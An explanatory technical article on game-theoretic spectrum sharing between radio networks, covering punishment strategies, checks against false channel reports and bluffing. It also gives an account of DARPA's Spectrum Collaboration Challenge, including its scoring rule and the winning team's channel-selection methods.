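An agent's power budget limits D, so the gain from breaking the deal is finite. If C is greater than F, the fraction is below 1, and a patient enough agent keeps the deal. The same reasoning applies to any division, fair or not, that gives each agent more than its full-spread rate. The economist James Friedman published a general version of the argument in 1971.

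The threat must also be believable, and it is, because full spread is a Nash equilibrium. No agent gains by being the only one to abandon the punishment.

An agent can always secure its full-spread rate by spreading its power evenly, so no agreement can hold it below that rate. Evenly spread interference does the most damage to an evenly spread signal. In the symmetric example with cross gains of 1/4 and power 10, a system that spreads gets 1.95 bits/s/Hz if its neighbour also spreads, and 2.44 if the neighbour concentrates the same power in half the band. Etkin and colleagues show that no signal of the same power punishes more harshly than evenly spread noise.

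### How patient the agents must be

In the symmetric example, each system keeps to its own half of the band. The table gives the rates in bits/s/Hz and the smallest discount factor that sustains the split.

| Power of each system | Keep the deal (C) | Cheat for one round (D) | Punishment (F) | Smallest δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.73 | 1.95 | 1.69 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 2.20 | 2.46 | 1.95 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 3.83 | 4.14 | 2.28 | 0.17 |
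| 1,000 | 5.48 | 5.80 | 2.32 | 0.09 |

At power 10, for example, an agent that cheats gains about 0.27 in the first round and loses about 0.25 in every later one. An agent that values the next round at just over half as much as this one has enough reason not to cheat.

Strong signals make agreements easier to keep. The one-round gain from cheating never exceeds about 0.32 bits/s/Hz in this example, but the loss from punishment keeps growing with power. Near power 4, where splitting the band is barely better than sharing it, the δ required to sustain the agreement approaches 1.

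The calculation assumes that the neighbour notices a breach after one round. If it takes k rounds, the cheat collects D in each of them, and δᵏ has to meet the threshold instead of δ. With a delay of ten rounds, the smallest δ that meets it rises from 0.52 to 0.94 at power 10, and from 0.17 to 0.84 at power 100. Rounds are short compared with the time that networks remain neighbours, so even these values may be realistic for fixed access points, though less so for phones that pass each other in the street.

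### A neighbour that cannot be threatened

Punishment deters an agent only if it leaves that agent worse off. Suppose two systems each have power 10, and system 1's signal reaches system 2's receiver with a gain of 0.8, but system 2's signal reaches system 1's receiver with a gain of only 0.05. Under full spread, system 1 gets a rate of 2.94 and system 2 gets 1.08. An even split of the band would give each 2.20, so system 1 would lose by accepting it, however patient it is. System 1 would need about 77% of the band to match its full-spread rate, which would leave system 2 with a rate of about 1.25.

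Etkin and colleagues calculated this kind of loss for two systems of equal power, with cross gains between 0 and 1. The loss was how far the weaker side fell short of the ideal division, the one with the highest product of rates, when neither system would accept less than its full-spread rate. When the signal was a tenth as strong as the noise, many combinations of cross gains caused a loss, but the worst was about 5%. When the signal was ten times as strong as the noise, fewer combinations did, but the loss reached 50% in very asymmetric cases.

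The losses are small at low power because noise matters more than interference, whatever the agents agree. At higher power, a threat fails only if the agents are more unequal, but the weaker agent loses more when it does. Several weak neighbours can sometimes make a threat work when one alone can't, because their interference adds up at the strong system's receiver.

### Punishing for a while

Punishing a cheater forever is a poor rule for real radios, because one mistaken observation would end cooperation for good. Etkin and colleagues suggest punishing for a fixed number of rounds instead, long enough to cancel the gain from cheating. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2009) built the scheme in *Repeated open spectrum sharing game with cheat-proof strategies* on this idea, which they call "punish-and-forgive".

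For very patient agents, the number of punishment rounds must exceed (D − C) / (C − F). In the symmetric example, the minimum is one round at power 100, two at power 10 and six at power 5. Agents must be more patient when the punishment is shorter. At power 10, δ must be at least 0.65 with two rounds of punishment, compared with 0.52 when the punishment never ends.

In the game of Wu and colleagues, only one agent transmits in each time slot, so an agent that steals a slot might otherwise have got nothing in it. Yongle Wu's thesis, which sets out the game in full, therefore uses a more cautious rule, under which the punishment must last more than D / (C − F) slots. If a stolen slot yields 4 Mbit (D), cooperation averages 3 Mbit per slot (C) and selfish play averages 2 (F), the punishment must last more than four slots.

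Somebody also has to catch the cheat. In Wu's design, the agent whose turn it is stops transmitting at secret moments and listens for others. More listening means fewer false alarms but less time for data. If the agent spends a fraction a of its slot listening, a false alarm occurs with probability q and each punishment lasts L slots, a very patient agent's average rate is

((1 − a)C + qLF) / (1 + qL)

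With C = 3, F = 1 and L = 10, an agent that listens for 5% of the slot and has a 1% false alarm rate averages 2.68. If it listens for only 1% of the slot and has a 20% false alarm rate, it averages 1.66, so most of the benefit of cooperating is lost even though nobody cheated. In Wu's simulations, where the signal was on average about 32 times as strong as the noise, two agents gained from cooperating once the cross gain averaged more than about 0.15 of the direct gain.

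Punishing isn't always an individual user's best policy, though. *Applications of Repeated Games in Wireless Networks*, a 2015 survey, describes a comparison of strategies for two Wi-Fi networks, including eternal punishment and tit-for-tat (copying the other network's last move). The best strategy depended on the quality of service the networks needed.

### When nobody can see who cheated

Wu's agents can at least detect that another user is transmitting. The secondary users in *Dynamic Spectrum Sharing Among Repeatedly Interacting Selfish Users With Imperfect Monitoring* (Xiao and van der Schaar, 2012) observe much less. A local server measures the total interference at one point, with some error, and broadcasts a distress signal when the measurement exceeds the primary user's limit. The signal doesn't identify which user is responsible, and measurement errors can trigger it even when the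 interference is within the limit.

Suppose agents trigger a punishment by mistake in 10% of cooperative rounds. Under the trigger strategy, cooperation lasts ten rounds on average before it collapses for good. With two-round punishments, honest agents spend one round in six punishing one another. Punishment can also harm the primary user, because all the agents transmit at full power at once. In their comparison, Xiao and van der Schaar had to let the punish-and-forgive schemes exceed the interference limit during punishments.

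Their own scheme punishes cheating by changing who transmits next. The users transmit one at a time, and each keeps a score of how much transmission time every user is still due. The user with the most urgent claim goes next. After a round without a distress signal, the waiting users' claims grow. After a round with one, the waiting users lose some of the time they were due, and the user that was transmitting gains it. Innocent users lose time along with the cheat, but no airtime is wasted. For users that keep to the schedule, the adjustments cancel out on average. A cheat makes the distress signal more frequent, so it loses more in future transmission time than it gains from its extra transmissions.

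Xiao and van der Schaar prove that this sustains efficient divisions under three conditions:

1. Any cheating by a waiting user makes the distress signal more likely.
2. The user whose turn it is gains nothing by changing its power.
3. The discount factor exceeds a threshold that they calculate.

Even with a perfect signal, the threshold in the formula can't fall below (N − 1)/N for N users, which is 0.5 for two users and 0.9 for ten. This minimum rises with N because users in a larger group wait longer for the turns that reward good behaviour. In the simulations, the threshold was between about 0.92 and 0.95, and rose with the measurement error and the rate of false alarms that the designers allowed.

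The scheme got a higher average rate than the older punish-and-forgive method at every error level and false alarm rate tested, even though Xiao and van der Schaar chose the best punishment length for punish-and-forgive each time. It also beat the best constant-power arrangement once cross gains were about as large as direct gains. It needs only a yes-or-no signal, whereas an earlier general theorem would require 19 distinguishable outcomes for users with ten power levels each.

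However, the scheme fails when interference between users is weak, because cheating becomes too tempting when a user can transmit alongside the scheduled user at nearly full speed. Users whose signals barely reach the server are also hard to deter. Before the scheme starts, the server has to learn how each possible breach would change its measurements. With five users and ten power levels each, this takes 226 numbers or test signals, and the agents have to repeat the process when the channels change.

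### Newcomers

A successful agreement attracts more users, who can ruin it without breaking any promise. *Sharing of Unlicensed Spectrum by Strategic Operators* (Teng, Guo and Honig, 2014) analyses mobile operators that arrive one after another and must each invest in equipment before transmitting. The regulator limits power at every frequency, so an operator that gets a smaller part of the band can't concentrate its power there. Under this limit, and with data rates calculated by Shannon's formula, every operator does better with equal, separate shares than when all of them use the whole band, if the signal is more than 1.62 times as strong as the noise. Operators punish a breach for a fixed number of rounds.

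If operators gave every newcomer an equal share of the band, more would enter until a share was barely worth the investment. Teng and colleagues propose that operators cooperate only while there are at most n* of them, the largest number that could still recover their investment if all of them used the whole band. If more enter, everyone uses the whole band until the number falls back to n*.

In one numerical example, 100 MHz is available and the signal is 100 times as strong as the noise. One operator alone would earn 333, and the investment costs 25 in the same units. Under full spread, three operators would earn 29 each and four would earn 21 each, less than the investment, so n* is 3. The three operators divide the band and earn 111 each, and the fourth stays out. Without the threat of full spread, 13 operators would enter and earn about 26 each.

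Teng and colleagues prove that this is an equilibrium for patient operators, but the operators may not carry out the threat. Suppose the fourth operator invests anyway. Once its money is spent, a new four-way split would earn everyone 83, while carrying out the threat would earn everyone 21. An operator that expects the others to choose the split will enter. Punishing a cheat raises the same problem, because both sides would gain by forgiving immediately. Teng and colleagues expect standards bodies to negotiate the allocation and suggest building the punishment into devices to make it harder to abandon.

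Such a threat protects the agents already in the band and may exclude a newcomer with the same legal rights. Regulators who open a band to all secondary users may not want an agreement that works this way.

### Bluffing

The models so far assume that agents know how much a punishment would hurt. Adlakha, Johari and Goldsmith (2007), in *Competition in Wireless Systems via Bayesian Interference Games*, showed how a better-informed agent can use a threat that it wouldn't carry out in a single round.

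A primary user and a secondary user repeatedly play a game in a band with two channels. In each round, the secondary user decides whether to enter, which uses power. If it enters, the primary user either withdraws to one channel or spreads over both, and the secondary user's best reply is to do the same. The primary user knows both cross gains. The secondary user knows how much interference it receives but not how much it causes, so it can't tell whether the primary user would prefer spreading to sharing.

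Suppose the primary user's power in the band is 10 times the noise in one channel, and the secondary user's signal reaches the primary user's receiver with a gain of 0.5. In a single round, the primary user should share, because it gets 1.73 bits per symbol by sharing and 1.28 by spreading. If there are two rounds and it spreads in the first, however, the secondary user may conclude that the primary user always spreads and so may stay out of the second. The primary user then gets 2.58 in the second round, so the bluff brings it a total of 3.86, compared with 3.46 for sharing twice.

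In a longer game, the bluff can work even if the secondary user has only a little doubt about the primary user's preference. Let ρ be the secondary user's initial estimate of the chance that the primary user really prefers spreading, and let d be the highest such chance at which entering would be worthwhile in a single round. Adlakha and colleagues prove that there is an equilibrium in which the secondary user stays out until about log ρ / log d rounds remain. If ρ is 0.1 and d is 0.5, it enters only when three rounds are left. In a game of 100 rounds, it stays out for 97, although if it had known the gain, it would have entered every time and the primary user would have shared.

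The model gives the primary user no legal protection from interference, so it also describes an established unlicensed network facing a newcomer. It assumes that the secondary user remembers everything but cares only about the current round, so it never accepts a loss to test the threat. The bluff also works only if the secondary user would lose by entering when the primary user spreads. A secondary user that could learn the true gain could not be bluffed, so the primary user has a reason to hide the gain or lie about it.

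### Checking the reported gains

An agent can benefit from lying even when everyone keeps the agreement that follows. In the example where the weak system's signal reaches the strong system's receiver with a gain of 10, the Nash bargaining solution gives the strong system 62% of the band. If the strong system reported the gain as 1.1, it would seem to lose little from a breakdown in bargaining, and the same rule would give it about 80%.

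Etkin and colleagues begin the repeated game with an added stage in which the systems measure the gains and check one another's reports. A system could cheat in this stage by sending its pilot signal at the wrong power or by reporting false measurements. Etkin and colleagues propose four checks, and if one of them exposes a lie, all systems spread their power forever.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
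|---|---|---|
| Test messages | A receiver that overstates the gain from another transmitter | Understated gains |
| Simultaneous pilots | A receiver that distorts some of its incoming cross gains but not others | A receiver that scales all of them by the same factor |
| Triangulation | A system that scales all its cross gains, incoming or outgoing | Lies that fit a possible layout, especially with few systems |
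| Rate detection | A system that transmits faster or slower than the agreed rate | An understated direct gain, if the system also transmits more slowly |

A test message uses the highest data rate that the reported gain could support. A receiver that overstated its gain can't decode the message, but one that understated its gain can.

For the second check, all the other transmitters send pilots at the same time, each at a secret random power, and the receiver reports the total power it measures. Suppose its true incoming gains are 0.2 and 0.6, but it has reported 0.2 and 0.3. If the secret powers are 5 and 10, it measures 7, while its reported gains imply 4. It doesn't know the powers, so it can't work out which false total would match its reported gains. If it had halved both gains, it could halve the total too, and the others would not notice.

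Triangulation can expose that lie. Signals weaken with distance, so the reported gains have to fit some physical arrangement of transmitters and receivers. Walls and fading add errors to the calculation, but these average out as the number of radios grows.

In rate detection, another system decodes some of an agent's messages to find out how fast it is transmitting. An agent that overstated its own direct gain could not reach its assigned rate, so this check could reveal the false report. The listening system must know the agent's code and receive its signal more clearly than the agent's own receiver does, which is more likely in a dense network.

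An agent that understates its direct gain and transmits as if the report were true passes all four checks, but in many cases it gains nothing. Suppose two systems with power 10 divide the band so that both get the same rate, 2.20 each. If system 1 reports half its true direct gain, the rule gives it 59% of the band to make up for the weaker channel it reported, and both rates fall to 1.91. System 1 could send 2.46 in its larger share, but the other system would notice the higher rate. Etkin and colleagues report that such a lie never benefits the liar when the rule fixes the ratio between the rates. When interference is strong, they find the same for rules that maximise the product or a weighted sum of the rates.

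The guarantee applies to a single liar in a large or dense network. The strong system that reported 1.1 instead of 10 has only one neighbour, and so only one incoming cross gain. Changing that gain therefore scales all its incoming cross gains uniformly, which simultaneous pilots can't detect. Test messages don't detect the lie either, because the report is too low. With two transmitters and two receivers, triangulation has only four distances, and almost any four distances fit some layout. Honest reporting is therefore hardest to enforce between two isolated neighbours, the simplest case in the theory.

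### Making lies unprofitable

Wu considers the four checks complex and hard to use when channels change quickly, and proposes two rules that don't require testing individual reports. Under both rules, agents report their channel quality in every slot, and one agent wins it.

The first rule gives the slot to the agent with the strongest reported signal and uses payments to keep reports honest. An agent pays according to how much its claim reduces the data that the others can expect to send. Suppose two agents each have a good channel, worth 4 Mbit per slot, or a bad one, worth 2, with equal probability, and they toss a coin if they report the same. An agent that reports a good channel then pays 1.5 to one that reports a bad channel, and nobody pays if the reports match. Reporting a good channel instead of a bad one therefore costs an agent 1.5, whatever the other agent reports. That report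 gains an agent 2 Mbit on average if its channel is good but only 1 if it is bad, so both types of agent do better by telling the truth.

Under this rule, all the money stays among the agents, whereas in a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction they pay an outside party. However, the agents need a way to pay one another, and each must know how the others' channels vary. *Repeated Games for Inter-operator Spectrum Sharing* (2015) finds that mobile operators are reluctant to exchange money for spectrum.

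Wu's second rule needs no payments. It gives each slot to the agent whose channel is best relative to its own average. If all K agents are honest, each wins 1/K of the slots in the long run, so the others can treat an agent that wins noticeably more as a cheat and punish it. The margin they allow for chance can shrink as they observe more slots. With four agents and a margin of three standard deviations, a cheat could exceed its fair share by about 16% over 1,000 slots without being caught, but by only about 1.6% over 100,000.

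Counting slots doesn't reveal which slots an agent takes. One of two agents could report an enormous value whenever its channel is better than its median and zero otherwise. It would win exactly half the slots, as an honest agent would. Under Wu's model of fading, its signal in those slots would average 1.69 times its long-run strength, compared with 1.5 for an honest agent. The other agent would lose some of its best slots. To detect this, the other agent would also have to check the reported values, which in this case would be too extreme to be genuine.

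Teng and colleagues deal with lies about traffic by having operators lend spectrum instead of paying for it. They note that this also keeps operators with few customers from making money by demanding payment for not causing interference. In each time slot, which could last from a few seconds to several minutes, every operator reports whether its traffic is high or low. An operator with low traffic lends a fixed amount of spectrum to one with high traffic, and everyone keeps track of the balances. An operator that has borrowed up to its limit must lend some spectrum before it can borrow again.

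Nobody can check a traffic report, but a false one hurts the operator that sends it. An operator that pretends to be busy uses up credit on spectrum it hardly needs and may lack that credit when it really is busy. One that pretends to be idle lends spectrum when it needs it most. Teng and colleagues prove that truthful reporting is an equilibrium for patient operators if the amount lent per slot is chosen suitably. In their example, two operators with different traffic patterns share 100 MHz, with signals 1,000 times as strong as the noise. Lending raised their total revenue to about five times what they would earn if both used the whole band, and 16% above what fixed halves would earn them. The proof allows only two traffic levels and assumes that traffic in one slot doesn't depend on traffic in the last. An operator that stays busy for hours would soon reach its borrowing limit and return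 to its fixed share.

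## What happened when independently built radio networks had to collaborate?

Simulations of negotiating radios usually give every agent the same design, but rival companies would design theirs differently. From 2016 to 2019, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran the Spectrum Collaboration Challenge, in which each team built its own radio network without knowing how the others' networks worked. Several of these networks then had to share one band with no central manager.

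Thirty teams from five countries signed up for DARPA's Spectrum Collaboration Challenge, and DARPA paid out more than $17 million in prizes, according to *Overview of the Colosseum* (Coleman, McKeever and colleagues, 2019). *DARPA SC2 Spectrum Collaboration Challenge* (Kurien, 2018) describes the competing networks as secondary users that had to make their own rules for sharing. Some matches also included a primary user, such as a radar or a sensitive receiver.

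### The test bed

DARPA needed matches it could repeat under the same conditions, so the radios didn't transmit over the air. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built an emulator called Colosseum, with 128 radio nodes that each combined a software-defined radio and a computer. Cables carried every signal to a central machine, which delayed and weakened it as real terrain would, based on three-dimensional models of streets, buildings and moving radios.

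Each radio received streams of data, called flows, to deliver to other radios in its own network. A flow could be a phone call, a video or a file. Coleman and colleagues describe scenarios such as soldiers sweeping a city, firefighters tackling a wildfire and shops with sudden surges of customers. In the "trash compactor" scenario, the shared band shrank from 20 MHz to 10 MHz and then to 5 MHz.

Kurien's group at MIT Lincoln Laboratory designed some of the scenarios to test whether networks could detect when they needed to coordinate. Networks that are far apart do best by using as much spectrum as they like, but they have to divide it once they come close together. In another scenario, an obstacle made the interference one-sided, so one network could ruin another's reception while receiving little interference itself. The interfering network can't detect the damage by listening, so it needs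 messages to learn about it.

At the first event, in December 2017, 19 teams played 475 matches. DARPA (2017) reported that the best networks could share spectrum with one other network and cause little interference, but that sharing among three remained difficult. In one match that Kurien shows, two networks moved to avoid each other, but both interfered with the third.

A year later, 15 teams played in groups of up to five networks, and the last round compared free sharing with a fixed plan. According to RCR Wireless, a trade news site, each team first played with four other networks under a plan that assigned it 5 MHz, and then had to beat that result with the divisions removed. DARPA (2018) reported that six of the eight highest-scoring teams did so, while the four other networks in the match also improved. However, a planner who knew each network's traffic might have made a plan that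 was harder to beat.

### A common language

The teams and DARPA developed the Collaborative Intelligent Radio Network (CIRN) Interaction Language, or CIL, so that networks that couldn't decode one another's signals could still exchange messages. One radio in each network, the gateway, published messages to all the other gateways. According to *SC2 CIL*, by Stojadinovic, de Figueiredo and colleagues, these messages travelled over Ethernet cable, so they used no spectrum and always arrived. Secondary users in the field can't count on such a reliable control channel.

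In the most widely used message, a network announced a spectrum voxel, a block of time and frequency that it was about to use. It gave the frequency band and either the start and end times or the share of the time that it would transmit, and it could add each transmitter's position and power. Networks used other messages to report how well they were doing. Primary users also sent messages giving the channel they used, the interference they measured and the limit they could tolerate.

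A voxel announcement lets a rival predict interference before it happens. In Embedded Intelligence Research's *Deep Learning Collaborative Radios* (2020), the start-up behind Zylinium, one of the teams, describes how its gateway did this. In a match with four other networks of ten radios each, the gateway calculated the distance from each of the 40 rival radios to each of its own ten. It then estimated how much power from the announced transmissions would reach each of its radios on each channel, and chose the channels with the least. Unlike the contract net, CIL let each network publish its plans and adjust to everyone else's, so no rival had to accept or reject anything.

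Performance reports showed a network whether its transmissions might be hurting somebody. Kurien's group built practice opponents that used them in a simple way. For every link and every frequency slot, their program calculated a cost:

cost = share of the link's own packets lost + ½ × loss to other networks

The program then found the assignment of links to slots with the lowest total penalty. A slot in which all of a link's own packets failed had a penalty of 1. A slot that worked perfectly for the link but ruined a rival's reception had a penalty of ½, so the link used it only if no harmless slot was available. These penalties resemble the interference prices of Huang and colleagues, except that the designer fixes the weight of a rival's loss. The program also left a slot unused if its penalty was too high for every link.

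### Which claims did anyone check?

The organisers checked some of the claims about spectrum use and scores, according to *Dynamic Spectrum Sharing*, a set of slides by Shea, who co-led the winning team. Colosseum's documentation includes a scenario for validating CIL messages, with 50 competing radios and one primary user.

To qualify, a network's announcements had to match its transmissions within set limits. Embedded Intelligence Research reports errors of 17% inside the announced blocks (limit 39%) and 5% outside them (limit 17%). These checks were practical because all the signals passed through one emulator, which provided a common record. Neighbouring networks in a city have no such record and would need something like the tests that Etkin and colleagues proposed.

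*Adaptive Wireless Networks for Spectrally Efficient Communication* (2020), from Purdue University, describes how false information still got through to one of the second-year teams. Rivals' reported positions and spectrum use were often wrong, which discouraged the team from making its network more cooperative. Some radios gave coordinates of all zeros, which the team first took for software bugs and later for a deliberate simulation of failed GPS reception. The team's own reports were often inaccurate too, because its gateway lacked up-to-date details from the other radios. Purdue recommended that the organisers enforce accuracy checks on positions as well as on spectrum use and scores.

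### A score that depends on the worst-off team

Embedded Intelligence Research describes the scoring rule of the final year. DARPA divided each match into one-second periods. Every flow was worth points and had requirements, such as a minimum data rate and a maximum delay. A team began to earn the points only after it had met the requirements for a set number of seconds in a row, called the hold time. If it failed to meet them for even one second, the count started again. With a hold time of ten seconds, a team lost eleven seconds of points for one bad second.

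Let sᵢ be the points that team i earns in a given second, and let T be the threshold. The score the team actually received was

sᵢ, if every team in the match had reached T

the lowest s of any team in the match, if not

Suppose three networks share a band, the threshold is 40, and network A can choose how many channels to use:

| A's choice | Points earned by A, B and C | Scores received by A, B and C |
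|---|---|---|
| Ten channels | 70, 45, 25 | 25, 25, 25 |
| Seven channels | 55, 45, 41 | 55, 45, 41 |
| Eight channels | 60, 45, 38 | 38, 38, 38 |

With ten channels, A delivers the most data but scores only 25, the same as C. By giving up three channels, A loses 15 points of its own traffic but raises its score from 25 to 55. As long as any network is below the threshold, all of them receive the weakest network's score, so a strong network gains by helping the weakest. It doesn't need patience or fear of retaliation to cooperate, as it would in a repeated game, because taking too many channels lowers its score in the same second.

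Once all three have passed the threshold, A and C are rivals again. A benefits from every channel it can take without pushing C below 40. If A takes one too many, A's score falls from 55 to 38.

A also can't see how close C is to the threshold. Bowyer, Greene and colleagues explain in *Reinforcement Learning for Mixed Cooperative/Competitive Dynamic Spectrum Access* that a team below the threshold had to report its actual score, while a team at or above it could report the threshold instead. In the second row of the table, C could therefore report 40, just as it could if it were scoring 90. A would learn that C had been close to the threshold only after pushing C below it.

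### When helping the weakest backfires

The shared score gives networks a reason to give up spectrum for a weak one, but it doesn't determine which network takes that spectrum. Purdue University's network ran into this problem at the second event, where teams still aimed to raise the lowest score throughout a match. Whenever a rival reported that it was meeting fewer requirements, Purdue's network narrowed its channels. In the test against a fixed plan, some rival was usually struggling at the beginning of each stage, so Purdue's network started by giving up spectrum. When its own results fell, it widened its channels again, but by then other networks had claimed most of the band, and it failed the test.

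For its second attempt, the team set a minimum channel width of 288 kHz, which its network kept no matter how badly the other networks were doing. The team also improved how the radios adapted to interference. The network passed, but because the team made both changes at once, the result doesn't show how much the minimum width contributed.

Cao and Zheng's bargaining groups avoid this problem because each channel goes to a particular agent. In the contest, a network that left a channel made it available to everybody.

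### How the winning network chose its spectrum

GatorWings, a team from the University of Florida, won the contest. Its gateway ran a decision engine that chose the network's channels, the flows it would carry, and when each radio would transmit. Bowyer and colleagues describe up to 40 channels and a repeating frame of ten time slots, which gives up to 400 combinations of channel and slot, called pockets. Ten radios form 90 sender-receiver pairs. If any pair could use any pocket, 400 pockets would allow 90⁴⁰⁰ possible schedules, a 782-digit number.

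The engine therefore solved the problem in stages:

1. Channel choice. The gateway picked a set of channels, based on all the teams' reported scores and on how busy each channel was.
2. Admission. The engine estimated how many pockets each flow needed and chose the flows that would earn the most points in the space available.
3. Scheduling. An optimisation program reserved pockets for flows that couldn't wait, and a search placed them in suitable time slots. Other flows took what was left. The engine then matched the schedule to real frequencies so that the link with the worst SINR did as well as possible.

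The admission stage could reject the most valuable flow. Suppose there are 30 pockets. A video needs 20 of them and earns 10 points, a file needs 15 and earns 9, and three phone calls need 5 each and earn 4 each. The engine would reject the video, because the video and two calls would fill all 30 pockets and earn 18 points, while the file and all three calls would fill the same 30 and earn 21.

Only the first stage involved other teams directly, and GatorWings built two versions of it. One was an expert system, a set of rules that an engineer wrote and tuned by hand. With two rivals, the rules were:

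| Rivals' reported scores | Change in the number of channels |
|---|---|
| Both below the threshold and well below GatorWings | Cut sharply, in proportion to GatorWings' lead over the better rival |
| One above the threshold, the other well below it | No change, but avoid the weaker rival's channels |
| At least one below the threshold, but both close to it | Add one |
| Both above the threshold, neither reporting more than GatorWings | Add one |
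| Both above the threshold, at least one reporting more than GatorWings | Add several, in proportion to the gap |

When the network needed channels, it first kept those that no rival was using, then added other empty ones. It then used the channels of rivals above the threshold, and those of struggling rivals last.

These rules apply the scoring formula by helping weak rivals and putting pressure on strong ones. The third rule is risky because adding a channel could keep a rival just below the threshold. The expert system also treated all rivals alike, although some networks withstood interference better than others, and it had little information to act on when every network reported the threshold.

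### Learning how to treat each rival

To deal with these weaknesses, Bowyer and colleagues tried reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices by trial and reward. Their gateway could recognise rivals from the characteristics of their CIL messages, so it kept a separate learner for each one. Each learner described its situation with five quantities:

- GatorWings' score relative to the threshold
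- the rival's reported score relative to the threshold
- whether that rival had the lowest score in the match
- how much bandwidth the rival was using
- how much of that bandwidth GatorWings was using too

The learner then chose how much of the rival's spectrum to use. After rounding, there were 80,000 possible situations and 20 possible choices in each, so a learner had 1.6 million combinations to evaluate. It estimated the long-term value Q of each with a standard method called SARSA:

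Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α( R + γ Q(S′, A′) − Q(S, A) )

Here S is the situation, A is the choice, and R is the match score that followed. S′ and A′ are the next situation and choice, γ is a discount factor, and α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Suppose the estimate is 300, the network then scores 40, and the estimated value of the next situation and choice is 320. With γ = 0.9, the value based on this experience is 40 + 0.9 × 320 = 328. With α = 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way there, to 302.8.

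The team trained the learners on records of earlier matches, which covered only some of the combinations. A small neural network estimated the missing values. In a match, each learner picked the option with the highest estimate for its rival, and the gateway combined the results.

Bowyer and colleagues compared the expert system and the learner in ten pairs of practice matches in the Austin scenario, with 20 MHz and the same two rivals in both matches of a pair. The expert system did better in four pairs, the learner did better in one, and they did about equally well in the other five.

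In one match that the expert system won, it scored much higher than the learner while using far fewer channels in the last stage. Bowyer and colleagues suggest that the learner had found that taking many channels works well on average, because networks in some layouts are far enough apart to reuse one another's spectrum. None of its five quantities described the layout, so it couldn't tell when the networks were too close for that. In another pair of matches, both rivals reported high scores while achieving low ones. The expert system relied on the reports and added channels, while the learner used few. Both versions scored very poorly, because those two rivals never passed the threshold in any match the team saw.

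Ten pairs are too few to settle which version was better. The networks' positions also varied within a pair. In the one pair that the learner won, the expert system's network was between its two rivals, where interference is worst, while the learner's network was at one end.

### Did machine learning win the contest?

Shea, of the GatorWings team, reports that rivals changed their strategies rapidly in the last few weeks of the contest, and that the team switched to the expert system because its learned policy couldn't catch up. DARPA (2019), however, announced that GatorWings had used reinforcement learning to optimise each pocket of spectrum, and called its engine one step beyond basic rule-based systems.

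Shea's account is more reliable on this point because he co-led the team. Even the learner that Bowyer and colleagues describe only helped choose the channels. Conventional optimisation did the rest, including optimising the pockets.

The learned policy's values were based on how particular rivals had reacted in past matches, so they were out of date as soon as a rival installed new software. The expert system responded only to the current scores. Shea also says the team had too little training data and that a learning system would probably need to explore more to cope with rapid changes. Researchers have since trained agents on a contest scenario with deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network to estimate the values.

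### Why the final was less cooperative

Ten teams reached the final in Los Angeles in October 2019. In each of the first five rounds, a team's result was the sum of its match scores, and one team was eliminated. A team that caused a match to fall below the threshold therefore hurt its own chances against teams in other matches.

In the sixth and last round, the five remaining teams played in every match, and only their ranks counted. For example, team A might be earning 45 points in a match while B earns 55 and C earns 41. If A takes more spectrum and pushes C down to 20, all of them receive 20 and the match is a draw. This would have lost A 25 points in an earlier round, but in the last round it turns second place into a tie. Embedded Intelligence Research concludes that aggression carried no penalty in the last round. That is true for a team that is behind, but a leader still loses its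 lead in a draw.

Zylinium originally designed its network to use only as much spectrum as it needed. Practice matches showed that other teams were taking more than their share, so it added aggressive modes. When the weakest team reported more than 75% of the threshold, the network took much more spectrum than it needed to disrupt the others. If it still scored less than 80% of what it expected, several of its radios transmitted at once on different frequencies, which let each one send a stronger signal. When the weakest team fell below 75% of the threshold again, the network lowered its aggressiveness by one level every three seconds. If Zylinium was last, it went straight to the most aggressive level.

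In one practice match on a 20 MHz band, Zylinium's network kept switching between about 7 MHz and 17 MHz, as would happen if each expansion pushed the weakest team's score back down. The trigger for expanding was also set below the threshold, so the network could expand while every team was still receiving the lowest score and its extra data earned nothing. GatorWings' design could also be aggressive, and Shea lists the choice of channels to jam among the things it adapted.

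GatorWings narrowly escaped elimination twice before beating MarmotE, a team from Vanderbilt University, by one point, according to RCR Wireless' *DARPA's Spectrum Collaboration Challenge*. Zylinium came third and attributed this mainly to realising too late how aggressive the other teams would be. The winning margin was too small to show much about which of the top designs was best at sharing.

At the event, DARPA's programme manager, Paul Tilghman, said that the competitors had fitted 3.5 times more signals into the spectrum than static or coarse sharing allows. The figure comes from an emulator with a perfect control channel, so it is a better guide to what is possible than to how the radios would perform in a real city.

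### Protecting the primary user

A primary user's receiver in the contest reported the total interference it measured but not its sources, much like the distress signal in Xiao and van der Schaar's scheme. Each network had to decide for itself how much to reduce its power.

Suppose three networks each contribute 4 units of interference and the limit is 10. One network can end the violation by cutting its contribution to 2, but each has an incentive to leave the cut to another. Purdue University's network lowered its power with every report of a violation, down to a tenth of its original level, on the assumption that the others would do the same. In several of its matches, the interference stayed above the limit for long periods. Zylinium's network stopped all its data traffic and sent only short coordination messages until the violation ended.

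Networks sharing a band with radar had to transmit in the gaps between its bursts. Zylinium's gateway worked out the timing of the bursts from the radar's interference reports. In one match, it detected a pattern that repeated every six seconds, divided it into tenths of a second, and signaled to the other radios which tenths they could use. In the hardest radar scenario, five copies of Zylinium's network shared the band with the radar and all reached the threshold.

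Coordinating five copies of one careful design is easier than coordinating five different designs. Shea shows a match in which another team caused the protection of a vehicle radar to fail. If one network in the band is careless, the careful ones can't protect a primary user unless somebody can identify that network and shut it down.

### What were the announcements worth?

The contest couldn't measure how much the networks gained from telling one another their plans. A fair test would have run the same teams in the same positions with the same traffic, with and without CIL. Stojadinovic and colleagues, from Rutgers University and Ghent University, explain that Colosseum could not switch CIL off for other teams' software. A team could turn off only its own use of the messages. Embedded Intelligence Research did this late in the second year and found that collaboration worked much better than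 sensing alone.

Stojadinovic and colleagues therefore built a much simpler test with real radios. Between 8 and 40 transmitter-receiver pairs shared 32 channels. In each one-second slot, every pair picked a channel at random. If two pairs picked the same one, they lost more than 99% of their packets. In half of the runs, the pairs heard one another's choices in advance and followed a back-off rule. If N other pairs had announced the same channel, a pair transmitted with probability

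1 / (N + 1)

Suppose two pairs have picked the same channel, so N is 1 for both. Without announcements, both transmit and nothing gets through. With announcements, each independently transmits with probability one half. Half the time only one pair transmits and its data gets through, a quarter of the time both transmit and collide, and a quarter of the time neither transmits. Each pair therefore gets a quarter of what it would have had on its own.

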